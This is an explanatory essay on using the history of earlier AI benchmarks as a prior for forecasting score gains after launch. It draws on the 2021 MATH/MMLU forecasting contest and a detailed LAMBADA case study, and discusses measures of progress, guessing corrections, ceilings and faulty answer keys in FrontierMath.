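# How fast AI benchmark scores rise after a benchmark is introduced, and how to use that record as a prior

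## The forecasting problem and where the idea came from

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical example is MATH, which Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, labelled by subject and difficulty, and a system's final answer must match the correct one exactly. Import AI (2021), a newsletter on AI research, reprinted a sample problem that is roughly as follows: Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. How many different pairs could Tom choose? There are six pairs of unlike colours, plus the pair of yellows, which makes seven. A system gets the point for answering 7, however it got there, and gets nothing for answering 6 after a page of nearly correct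 working. The system's score on MATH is the percentage of problems it answers correctly.

The paper that introduces a benchmark normally includes results for a few systems that already exist. The best of these is the launch score, which for MATH was 6.9%. Other researchers then try their own systems, and the best score at any later date is the highest that any system has reached by then under the benchmark's rules. (Researchers often call this the "state of the art", or SOTA.)

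Suppose someone wants to predict, soon after a benchmark is launched, what the best score will be in a year. They can't extend the trend in past results, as they could for an older benchmark, because they have only the launch score and perhaps a couple of weaker results from the same paper, all from a single date. They could instead analyze the tasks and what a system would have to learn to do them, or look at how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks after those were introduced.

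People reason in this last way about ordinary things. Suppose a builder promises a couple a new kitchen in six weeks. The couple ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took, and the answers are 6, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 15 and 22 weeks. These ten kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A base rate is how often, or how much, something happened in those cases. Here, one kitchen in ten was ready within six weeks, and half took eleven weeks or more. Before work starts, the couple might therefore put about 10% on the builder keeping the promise and another 10% or so on the job taking twenty weeks or more. That spread of probabilities is their prior, the distribution a forecaster holds before seeing results specific to the case. They would revise it if, for example, the plumber opened the wall and found rot.

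The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind this kind of forecasting in the 1970s. They found that people who plan from the details of their own project tend to underestimate its cost and duration, because they pay too little attention to how similar projects went. A known difficulty with forecasting from similar projects is that every case belongs to many classes. The couple could have asked only about kitchens by the same builder, or only about kitchens in old houses, and they might have got a different answer each time. Likewise, a new mathematics benchmark with a launch score under 10% could be compared with all benchmarks, only those for language models, only mathematics tests, or only tests that also launched with scores under 10%, and scores may not have risen equally fast in all of those groups.

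### The 2021 contest

The proposal to forecast progress on a benchmark from the record of earlier ones came out of a set of forecasts that missed badly. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley, which had also released the MATH benchmark, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters had until the end of September to predict the best score on four benchmarks as of June 30 each year from 2022 to 2025.

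Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models, which are systems that learn to predict and produce text. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a collection of multiple-choice exams at high school, college and professional level. The other two benchmarks test computer vision. In Something Something v2, a system must recognise what is happening in short videos, and in adversarial CIFAR-10 it must classify small images deliberately altered to fool it.

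In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Steinhardt restated the rules for the two language benchmarks, which covered much that the phrase "best score" leaves undefined. On MATH, a system could write out its working before giving an answer, and its developers could train it on anything except the test problems. On MMLU, they could not train it specifically on MMLU data. The result had to be published in a paper or through an AI company's official channels, but the system itself did not have to be public. If a MATH result was ambiguous, Steinhardt would decide.

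Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years, and Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70. Eli Lifland, who took part, gives a count of 146 in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* (2022), but that covers the whole contest, which also included two questions about computing power. The counts may differ because many people answered only some of the questions. Forecasters entered full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both their central guess and their 90% interval, the range that should contain the true result nine times out of ten.

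The results for June 2022 came out as follows.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points | Yes |

The most surprising result was on MATH, where the forecasters expected the best score to rise about 6 points from 6.9%, but it rose more than 43. They had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt in 2021. Lifland had predicted even slower progress than the crowd on both language benchmarks.

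If the four questions were independent and the 90% intervals were well calibrated, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. But the questions weren't really independent, because the same improvements in language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The two misses are therefore closer to one and a half independent misses than to two. The vision benchmarks went roughly as expected, though progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found that somewhat worrying, since resistance to deliberate tampering is a safety property and it seemed to be lagging behind everything else.

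The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical writing, which Google released on June 30, the day the questions resolved. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. If the contest had closed one day earlier, the correct answer would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too optimistic. This makes the central guess more forgivable than the table suggests, but it doesn't excuse the shape of the distribution, which left almost no probability for a jump that was evidently possible within the year.

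### Was it the forecasters' fault?

Steinhardt considered several ways in which the contest, and not AI progress, might have been the unusual thing.

One was money. A pool of $5,000 among 60 to 70 people is about $80 each per benchmark, or $20 per question. The average was probably lower for the 2022 questions, because the payouts grew with the time horizon. Only $3,000 of the $30,000 across all six questions was for 2022, so if the questions shared it equally, the average reward for forecasting the 2022 MATH score was under $10, too little to motivate a week of research.

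Another was Hypermind's interface, which capped the standard deviation of the distributions forecasters could enter, so on some questions they could not express as much uncertainty as they felt. Lifland complained about this in 2021, before anyone knew the results, and said all of his distributions would have had much longer tails without the cap. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* also remembered the cap, and added that Hypermind displayed the current best score next to the question, which may have pulled less informed forecasters' predictions down towards it.

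Then there was skill. Professional forecasters mostly work on geopolitics, and perhaps the best of them had stayed away.

Steinhardt thought all of these were plausible but none was sufficient, mainly because of a second forecast that did not share the contest's defects. He had paid Samotsvety Forecasting, a team with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They used a different tool, Elicit, which let them draw any distribution. They gave about a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would be no higher than 50.3%, the score reached in June 2022. A score of 50% must have been much further out in the tail of any forecast they would have made for 2022.

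Lifland's forecasts are the other check on whether the interface caused the misses. He had published them in 2021 with complaints about the interface that covered every question. Steinhardt did not read those complaints as applying to MATH in 2022, and after the results Lifland more or less agreed. He hadn't made his forecast on that question as wide as the interface allowed. He would probably have given higher scores more weight with a more flexible interface, but he thought it 90% likely that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He was less sure about MMLU, and gave a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. So the cap may explain a fair part of the MMLU miss and very little of the MATH one.

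These two checks are less independent than they look, because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety. Still, a well-paid team with no cap on its distributions made the same kind of error as a badly paid crowd with a cap, which makes it hard to blame the contest's design.

Steinhardt suspected that machine learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. He had no recorded predictions from them, so he relied on his own published surprise at the 2021 forecasts and his sense that most colleagues expected less progress than he did. He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI systems could do. Import AI's headline about the benchmark used the word "unbeatable". His group had itself found that accuracy on MATH increased very slowly as models got larger, and concluded that, if those trends continued,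 substantial progress would need new algorithms, not just larger models. That conclusion was reasonable, but it gave no basis for predicting how soon the new algorithms would come.

This result does not show that forecasters always underestimate AI progress. When a reader suggested something similar to Lifland, he pointed to an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, which had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimated AI progress. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier finding. Steinhardt's talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) also discussed what people should and should not conclude from the result.

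### The proposal to use base rates

In a comment on Steinhardt's results, a reader asked whether there was a general lesson about forecasting a benchmark like MATH. Lifland identifies the commenter in a retrospective as Owain Evans, an AI researcher. The comment is a couple of paragraphs long and contains two separate ideas.

The first is about how uncertain the forecasters should have been. As far as Evans remembered, the only results on MATH at the time of their predictions came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by training it further on mathematics, but had only shown its much larger successor GPT-3 a few worked examples. Nobody had yet reported results with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, or with self-consistency, in which it answers the same question many times and the most common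 answer is used. GPT-2's accuracy was below 15% for nearly every subject and level of difficulty. Evans noted that this pattern could come from a model that doesn't understand the questions, or equally from one too weak at basic arithmetic to have a chance on most of them.

The two diagnoses lead to very different forecasts. A model that understands nothing is presumably a long way from 50%. If the trouble is arithmetic, learning to reliably add two-digit numbers or do elementary algebra could let a model solve many more problems at once, and Evans expected mathematics scores to be jumpier than others for this reason. A forecaster can't tell from a launch score of 7% which diagnosis is right. If twenty groups had spent three years on the benchmark and were all still stuck at 7%, the score would be more informative, because it would reflect how hard the tasks are. With two models and hardly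 any methods tried, it mostly reflects how little work anyone has done yet.

Evans therefore thought the distribution should have been wide. Scores above 95%, the level of a human expert, would still have deserved a very low probability, but scores of 80% or higher should have had more than a 5% chance. That would have put the 95th percentile of the MATH forecast above 80%, so the actual result of 50.3% would have fallen well inside the 90% interval, even with the central guess still at 12.7%. Evans admitted that this was hindsight and did not claim to have made such a prediction in 2021.

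Evans's second idea was to use data to check whether 5% was the right figure, by looking at how performance improved on past benchmarks after the papers that introduced them. One example was LAMBADA, which tests whether a system can supply the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, though partly because later researchers approached the task in a new way. The best score on MATH rose similarly, from 6.9% to 50.3% in just under sixteen months. Evans suggested that someone plot the same thing for many benchmarks using Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, but warned that some of its data was missing.

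Lifland accepted the criticism. He said his mistakes included giving too little weight to "the base rate for fast progress" on new language benchmarks and underestimating how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. He guessed that progress after a benchmark's release had often been very fast since the 2017 introduction of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He gave the example of SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which systems passed the human score in about a year and a half, but said he had not seen a thorough analysis.

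Steinhardt tried a rough version of the method that same month, when he forecast the MATH score for June 2023. He began with the benchmark's own history and estimated that scores had risen about 2.9 points a month since launch. Twelve more months at that rate would have brought the score to 85%. He then looked at a published chart of progress on a number of older benchmarks, where an immediate huge gain often seemed to be followed by slower ones. So he guessed that MATH would now advance at 60% of its earlier rate, which gives 71%. After weighing other considerations and moving a little towards the Metaculus forecast, he settled on a median of 73%. The actual score was 69.6%.

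That was a good forecast, but Steinhardt read the 60% figure in it off a chart by eye, and he was using it for a benchmark that had already had its big jump. For a benchmark that has only a launch score, a forecaster would need to know how often the big jump comes within the first year. LAMBADA and SuperGLUE are poor guides to that by themselves, because people remember them for how fast their scores rose. A benchmark whose best score rose from 7% to 9% in its first year would be an equally good data point, but someone writing a comment is much less likely to think of it.

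## The LAMBADA case step by step

LAMBADA, the benchmark Evans gave as an example, consists of 10,022 short passages from novels, each missing its last word, which a system has to supply. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues introduced it in *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) to test whether a system can follow a story over several sentences. They looked for passages whose last word people can guess after reading the whole passage, but not after reading only the final sentence.

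In one LAMBADA passage, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery discuss a craftsman, speaking in that order, and the passage ends: "And Polish, to boot," said ___. The missing word is "Gabriel". Someone who has followed the conversation can work out that Gabriel is probably speaking again, but from the last sentence alone the speaker could be anyone. In another passage, the narrator sits under a tree with toast, fruit and cold water, which almost make up for the lack of something. The answer is "coffee", which appears nowhere earlier in the passage. Only the exact word counts as correct, even if a synonym would make sense.

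### Two filters

The passages came from the Book Corpus, a large collection of unpublished novels. Paperno and colleagues kept half the novels as training text and took the test passages from the other half, so that a system could not learn about a character from the rest of the same book. They then filtered the passages twice.

The first filter used four language models, each of which gives a probability to every word that might come next. Paperno and colleagues dropped a passage if any of the four gave the correct word a probability of 0.00175 (about 1 in 570) or more. This threshold is strict because a model's top-ranked word nearly always has a probability far above that, so a passage was very unlikely to survive if any of the models ranked the correct word first.

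Crowdsourced workers did the second round of filtering. One person read a whole passage and guessed the last word. If the guess was right, a second person did the same. If that guess was also right, up to ten more people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. The passage went into LAMBADA only if all of them failed. Out of every 100 passages that entered this round, about 85 dropped out at the first step, 6 or 7 at the second and 3 to 5 at the third. About one in 25 remained, and each passage in the finished set cost an average of $1.24.

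The filters also changed what kind of word was missing. The last word had appeared earlier in less than 15% of the passages that people were asked to judge, but in more than 80% of the ones that survived, where nearly half of the missing words were names. A word that is impossible to guess from one sentence but easy to guess from five has usually been mentioned in the other four. A system that chose only among the words in the passage would therefore rule out the right answer less than a fifth of the time.

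### The launch scores

Paperno and colleagues tested several language models and some simple guessing rules on LAMBADA and on an unfiltered control set of about 5,000 passages in the same format from the same novels.

| Method | LAMBADA | Unfiltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random word from the whole vocabulary | 0% | 0% |
| Random word from the passage | 1.6% | 0% |
| Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3% | 0% |
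| N-gram model | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| N-gram model with cache | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| Simple recurrent network | 0% | 15.4% |
| LSTM | 0% | 21.9% |
| Memory Network | 0% | 8.5% |

An n-gram model predicts the next word from how often each word followed the previous few words in the training text. The cache version also gives more weight to words that appeared recently. The last three are neural networks, and two of them, the LSTM and the Memory Network, have a way to retain information from further back.

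The launch score of 7.3% came from a rule that picks a capitalised word at random, which is sometimes the right name. The trained models scored between 0 and 0.1%.

The right-hand column shows that the models weren't badly built, since the LSTM predicted the correct last word for more than a fifth of ordinary passages. It got none of the LAMBADA passages right because Paperno and colleagues had already removed passages that were easy for similar models. The models they used for filtering were different from the ones they tested, but closely related, and they wrote of LAMBADA that standard language models "are bound to fail on it by design". The zeros therefore reflect the filter at least as much as the difficulty of the passages.

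A reader in June 2016 could have found other reasons to distrust the launch score. Paperno and colleagues called their evaluation "very preliminary" and suggested that more tuning, or an attention mechanism (which lets a network weigh different parts of a text), might do better. They also said they had not been able to re-implement the models that did best on a closely related dataset, in which a system fills in a name missing from the summary of a news article. Models of that family produced the jump to 49%.

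### From 7.3% to 49%

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, started from the observation that the answer appears earlier in the passage in 83% of cases. (Later counts on the test set came out slightly lower, at 81 or 82%.)

They used this in two ways. First, they collected 1.8 million passages from the Book Corpus whose last word also appears earlier in the passage, and used about 1.6 million of them for training. This took little work, since the last word of each passage is the answer and nobody has to check it by hand. Second, they treated the task as reading comprehension. They turned the final sentence into a question with a blank and used the sentences before it as the text, and the system had to choose its answer from the words in that text. Several models for this kind of problem already existed.

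The Attention Sum Reader is the easiest of these to follow. A neural network goes through the passage in both directions and produces a list of numbers, a vector *h*ᵢ, for each position *i*. Another network turns the question into a single vector *g*. The model then compares every position with the question and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ · *g*) / Σⱼ exp(*h*ⱼ · *g*)

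A word's score is the sum of the weights at every position where it occurs, and the model answers with the highest-scoring word. Suppose "Julia" occurs twice, with weights of 0.25 and 0.20, and "Owen" occurs once, with a weight of 0.35. The model answers "Julia", because its score of 0.45 is higher than the 0.35 for "Owen". The Gated-Attention Reader chooses its answer in the same way, but compares the passage with the question repeatedly, over several layers.

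Chu and colleagues reported these results. Every system in the table chooses its answer from the words in the passage, and the simple rules and language models also skip very common words such as "the".

| Method | LAMBADA | Unfiltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| Most frequent word | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| LSTM | 9.2% | 2.4% |
| N-gram model with cache | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Stanford Reader | 21.7% | 7.0% |
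| Stanford Reader, modified | 32.1% | 7.4% |
| Attention Sum Reader | 41.4% | 8.5% |
| Attention Sum Reader with extra features | 44.5% | 8.6% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 45.4% | 8.8% |
| Gated-Attention Reader with extra features | 49.0% | 9.3% |

Picking the most frequent word in the passage beats the launch score by more than four points. This method requires no learning, so anyone could have used it on the day the benchmark came out.

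Restricting the language models to words in the passage raised their scores by roughly ten points. The n-gram model with a cache went from 0.1% to 11.8% and the LSTM from 0% to 9.2%, although both also had new training data. The rest of the gain needed a different kind of model. The LSTM in this table trained on the same 1.6 million passages as the reader models and, like them, chose its answers from the words in each test passage, but it scored almost 40 points below the best of them.

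Design details also mattered a lot. The Stanford Reader learns one vector for a word when it occurs in the text and a separate one for the same word as an answer. That suited the news dataset it was built for, where the same few answers recurred. In LAMBADA the answer can be almost any word, so many of the answer vectors got little training. When Chu and colleagues changed the model to use one vector for both purposes, its score rose by more than ten points. The extra features in the table, which were also simple, added three or four points. They included how often a word occurs in the passage and whether the word before it matches the word before the blank.

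To see how much room was left, one annotator, a native English speaker, tried 100 LAMBADA passages and got 86 right. Two people had already guessed each passage correctly during the filtering, but some of those guesses must have been lucky, which is presumably why a third person did not get 100%. The 86% became the usual figure for human performance on LAMBADA, but it is a rough estimate. With 100 passages, sampling error alone gives a range of about 78% to 91%, and another annotator might have been better or worse at the task.

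The same 100 passages suggest which part of the problem the new systems had solved. The best reader got 84% of the 19 passages that required only keeping track of who was speaking right. It got 38% of the 21 that required coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing) and 21% of the 24 that required outside knowledge. The samples are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if the quick gains came from the easier passages.

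### Was it the same task?

On the unfiltered passages, the system that scored 49.0% on LAMBADA got only 9.3%, less than half the original LSTM's score. This is mostly because only 14.1% of the unfiltered passages contain the answer, so a system that always chooses a word from the passage can't score higher than that. The annotator got 36% on these passages, so they are hard for people as well. Chu and colleagues wrote that they had not solved the general problem of language modelling, and that no single model did well on both sets.

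Paperno and colleagues had intended LAMBADA to test general-purpose models trained on ordinary text, and said that the training novels were not meant for building special systems that only predict the final word of such passages. But they stated this as an expectation about future work, and other researchers accepted 49% as the new best score. A forecaster in 2016 who correctly predicted that general-purpose language models would stay near zero for a while would still have been wrong about the best score on the benchmark.

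### Dating the jump

The LAMBADA paper appeared in June 2016. Chu and colleagues first posted theirs about four months later, on October 26, and revised it on December 19 and again on February 16, 2017. The February version reports a score of 49%. Authors often add better results when they revise a paper, so this score may not have been in the October version. The best score therefore reached 49% within eight months of launch, and possibly within four.

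Of the main ingredients, the Attention Sum Reader had been public since March 2016, three months before LAMBADA, and the Gated-Attention Reader came out in the same month as LAMBADA. The Attention Sum Reader alone, without the extra features, accounts for 34 of the 42 points between 7.3% and 49%. So a model that predated the benchmark could deliver about four-fifths of the gain once someone had assembled suitable training passages. Other researchers didn't have the whole benchmark at first, because Paperno and colleagues held back the test passages for a public competition.

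Dhingra, Yang and colleagues (2017) scored higher than 49% within the first year, reaching 51.6% in March 2017 in *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They ran a standard program that detects coreference and gave its output to the Gated-Attention Reader as links between distant parts of the passage. They tried two sizes of the model, and the one that did better on the validation passages scored 51.1% on the test, so a stricter reader might use that number. The first-year gain is 44.3 points if we use 51.6%.

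### The next three years

After that the best score rose much more slowly.

| Date | System | Score | How it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Random capitalised word | 7.3% | Picks from the passage |
| By February 2017 | Gated-Attention Reader with extra features | 49.0% | Picks from the passage |
| March 2017 | Gated-Attention Reader with coreference links | 51.6% | Picks from the passage |
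| April 2018 | Gated-Attention Reader with a new coreference layer | 55.7% | Picks from the passage |
| July 2018 | Universal Transformer | 56.3% | Picks from the passage |
| October 2018 | Attention Sum Reader with entity tracking | 59.2% | Picks from the passage |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 63.2% | Predicts any word, with a filter |
| November 2019 | BiDAF with coreference training | 63.7% | Picks from the passage |

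Most of these systems came from researchers working on the weakness that Chu and colleagues had found. Dhingra, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Models for Reasoning over Multiple Mentions using Coreference*, changed how the network carries information from one mention of a character to the next. Hoang, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension*, added features such as the likely speaker of each quotation, and trained the model to predict repeated names as a side task. Each group's main idea raised the score of its own starting model by only about 1.5 to 4 points.

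A surprising share of the progress came from running old models better. The plain Gated-Attention Reader scored 45.4% when Chu and colleagues ran it, 50.0% in the first paper by Dhingra and colleagues, who attributed the difference to a newer release of the code, and 54.0% in their second. Hoang and colleagues got 55.6% from a simplified Attention Sum Reader before adding any of their own ideas, 14 points more than the original had scored two years earlier. They gave it ready-made word vectors, replaced the names with placeholders, and searched more widely for good settings. Later groups also removed training passages whose answer was a very common word.

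The slow period is ambiguous in much the same way as the launch score. The remaining passages may have been hard, but it's also possible that 55% was within reach in 2017 and hardly anyone was trying. Hoang and colleagues' list of best scores has no entries between March 2017 and April 2018, and the papers on either side of that gap come from largely the same group.

### A second history in the original format

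Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) tested their model both ways in *Universal Transformers*. The model is a transformer variant that applies the same processing step repeatedly and can use more steps for some words than for others. It scored 56.25%, the figure in the table, when it chose the word from the passage, and 19% when it had to predict the word from the whole vocabulary, as Paperno and colleagues had originally intended. An ordinary transformer and an LSTM both scored 0% in that second format, more than two years after the benchmark's launch.

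OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of text from the web. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced it, reports "zero-shot" results, meaning that the model had no training on the particular task. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 raised the accuracy of language models from 19% to 52.66%. Many of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, so its developers added a filter that ruled out very common words like "the" and "and". This raised the score to 63.24%. Without the filter, GPT-2 would have scored below Hoang and colleagues, so it set a record only if one allows this small correction to its output.

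LAMBADA scores changed very differently over time in the original format. The best language model scored 0.1% in June 2016, and standard models were still at zero two years later. Accuracy then rose past 50% in well under a year.

In *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding*, Cheng and Erk (2019) narrowly beat GPT-2 with a far smaller model. They took BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model from 2017, and trained part of it to connect mentions of the same character. Their score of 63.71% is the average of four training runs, the best of which reached 64.62%. They used an average because the results varied a good deal with the random starting point. Without this training, their version of BiDAF scored 59.1%, about the same as the best system of the year before.

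The comparison excludes some well-known models, including BERT, a widely used language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT's training text included the Book Corpus, which contains the test passages with their last words in place. Someone looking for the highest LAMBADA score on record might unknowingly use one from a model like that.

Much larger language models, including GPT-3 in 2020 and Google's PaLM in 2022, scored higher still. Their developers also tested them with a few solved passages in the prompt, which changed the format again.

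### What one case supports

LAMBADA scores rose by more than 40 points in the first year from under 10% at launch, so a prior that rules out such a gain is wrong. One case can't show how often such gains happen, and there are reasons to think LAMBADA was unusually favourable. Its creators selected passages that the models of the time failed on, which lowered the launch score without making the passages equally hard for a different kind of model. Effective methods for a similar task also already existed, but nobody had tried them on LAMBADA.

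Both of these facts were in the original paper or easy to find in June 2016. A forecaster can likewise check whether a new benchmark's creators removed the questions that models could answer, and which existing methods are missing from the results table. It also helps to check whether the launch score came from a model. MATH and LAMBADA had almost the same launch score, but only MATH's came from language models.

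I would be wary, though, of saying that anyone should have predicted 49%.

Paperno and colleagues, who created LAMBADA, guessed that success would depend on models with a longer-term memory. They also wrote that they would be surprised if minor changes to their models led to human-level performance, and they were right about that for years.

The later scores show why it is risky to extrapolate from a fast first year. The best score rose 44.3 points in the first year but only about 4 in the second, from 51.6% to 55.7%, which is 9% of the first-year gain. Steinhardt's 60% assumption, which worked well for MATH, would have forecast 78% for June 2018, 22 points too high. Progress sped up again in the third year, when the best score rose another 7.5 points, about half of them from GPT-2.

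Even the first-year gain depends on which results we count. It is 41.7 points if we take the well-known 49% as the year's best score, and 44.3 points if we include the March 2017 result. For language models that predict from the whole vocabulary, the gain was probably close to zero.

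## Choosing the measure, the starting point and the time window

As LAMBADA showed, the size of a first-year gain depends on which results count. Someone who made that choice separately for each of thirty benchmarks could get almost any base rate, so it's better to set the rules before looking at the cases.

### Three measures of a rise

If *p* is the launch score, *q* is the best score a year later and *c* is the ceiling, all as fractions, then the gain in percentage points is 100 × (*q* − *p*). The share of the gap closed is (*q* − *p*)/(*c* − *p*).

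The third measure is the change in log-odds. A system that scores 75% gets three answers right for each one wrong, so its odds are 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. The change is the later log-odds minus the earlier log-odds, and a change of 0.69 means the odds doubled.

The best LAMBADA score rose 41.7 points, from 7.3% to 49.0%. That is 53% of the gap to the ceiling (41.7/78.7) if the ceiling is the 86% that one annotator scored, or 45% (41.7/92.7) if the ceiling is 100%. The log-odds rose by 2.50, from ln(0.073/0.927) = −2.54 to ln(0.49/0.51) = −0.04, so the odds of a right answer grew about twelvefold.

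The table compares this with the rise on MATH and with two invented cases.

| Rise | Points | Share of the gap to 100% | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, 7.3% to 49.0% | 41.7 | 45% | 2.50 |
| MATH, 6.9% to 50.3% | 43.4 | 47% | 2.61 |
| 85% to 95% | 10.0 | 67% | 1.21 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 | 1% | 2.31 |

LAMBADA and MATH show about the same rise on every measure because their starting and final scores were nearly the same. The rise from 85% to 95% is about a quarter of LAMBADA's in points and about half in log-odds, but it is the largest in the table by share of the gap closed, since two-thirds of the errors disappeared. Log-odds instead magnify small gains at the bottom of the scale, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% is almost as large as LAMBADA's entire rise.

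The choice of measure matters when a forecaster applies one benchmark's gain to another. Suppose a new benchmark launches at 30% and its scores rise as much as LAMBADA's did. The predicted score is 72% if the gain is measured in points, 61% if it is measured as a share of the gap to 100%, and 84% if it is measured in log-odds. For a launch score of 85%, the three results are 127%, 92% and 99%. A score of 127% is impossible, which is the main argument against using points alone. But forecasting questions are usually about scores, and points are the easiest measure to check against the original papers.

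### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, part of the score is luck. Suppose a system knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance *g* of being right. Its score is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which rearranges to

*k* = (*p* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

MMLU has four options per question, so *g* is 25%. After correction for guessing, the best score in June 2022 falls from 67.5% to 57%, and the contest's forecast falls from 57.1% to 43%. The forecasters' underestimate grows from 10 points to 14.

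Correcting for guessing has a larger effect when questions have only two options. A rise from 60% to 80% becomes a rise from 20% to 60%, so the gain doubles to 40 points and the change in log-odds goes from 0.98 to 1.79. The share of the gap to 100% that the rise closes stays at one half, because the correction multiplies the gain and the gap by the same factor. Measuring the share closed therefore has an advantage when a collection mixes multiple-choice tests with open questions.

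The formula assumes that a system either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but real systems can often rule out an option or two. The right value of *g* also depends on the dataset. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that the floor is 50% when two answers are equally common, but not when they are unbalanced. If "no" is correct nine times out of ten, a program that always answers "no" scores 90%.

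### Launch scores of zero

A score of 0% has no log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common fix is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one, so that *x* right answers out of *n* give a score of (*x* + ½)/(*n* + 1).

The LSTM in the LAMBADA paper scored 0% on 5,153 test passages. With the fix, its log-odds are −9.24, so a rise to 49% is 9.20, nearly four times the figure based on the launch score. If the test had contained only 100 passages, the same zero would have given a rise of 5.26. Paperno and colleagues also rounded scores to one decimal place, so "0" could mean as many as two correct passages, which would put the starting log-odds at −7.63. Numbers this sensitive to test length and rounding shouldn't go into an average. For launch scores under about 1%, I would use points or the share of the gap instead.

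### Where the ceiling is

Ott and colleagues think the best ceiling would come from studying each benchmark closely and using a standard such as the performance of human experts, but the vast majority of benchmarks lack such data. Where the data exist, they can come from very few people. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reports that six university students each tried 20 problems from MATH. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, losing marks only to small arithmetic errors. The rise to 50.3% closed 52% of the gap if the medallist's score is the ceiling, and 131% if the other student's score is.

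Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, avoid human scores for this reason, and because a benchmark can still separate systems that have all passed the human level. They use the best score any model has reached so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. This suits their purpose of finding out whether a benchmark still separates the top models. It doesn't work for measuring first-year gains, because a benchmark whose top score rose from 5% to 8% and then stopped would count as having closed its whole gap.

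Wrong answer keys limit scores regardless of how well people perform. If 10 questions in 100 have a wrong key, a system that answers everything correctly gets 90%. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, finds that the makers of new benchmarks copied many such errors unchanged from older datasets.

The share of faulty problems in a benchmark can be very hard to judge, even for the people who run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems in four tiers. At release, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) used 10% as a cautious figure. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the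 final count in the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

In the first three tiers of FrontierMath, 128 of 300 problems had errors. If every error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored about 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% on those tiers before the correction, which is about seven-eighths of that ceiling. The ceiling is rough because a system can sometimes match a faulty answer key.

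In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once across all the model runs it had on file. It concluded that about 20% of the problems were sound but probably beyond the models of the time. In hindsight, faulty problems may account for much of that 20%.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The new leader, Claude Fable 5, reached 87% on the first three tiers. Subtracting the earlier 50% from that score would count the effect of repairs to the test as progress in AI.

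An error ceiling isn't quite a hard limit either, because a system that reproduces the benchmark's wrong labels could score above it. Land found one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) that agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. That would be expected if it had been trained on the benchmark's answers or tuned too closely to them.

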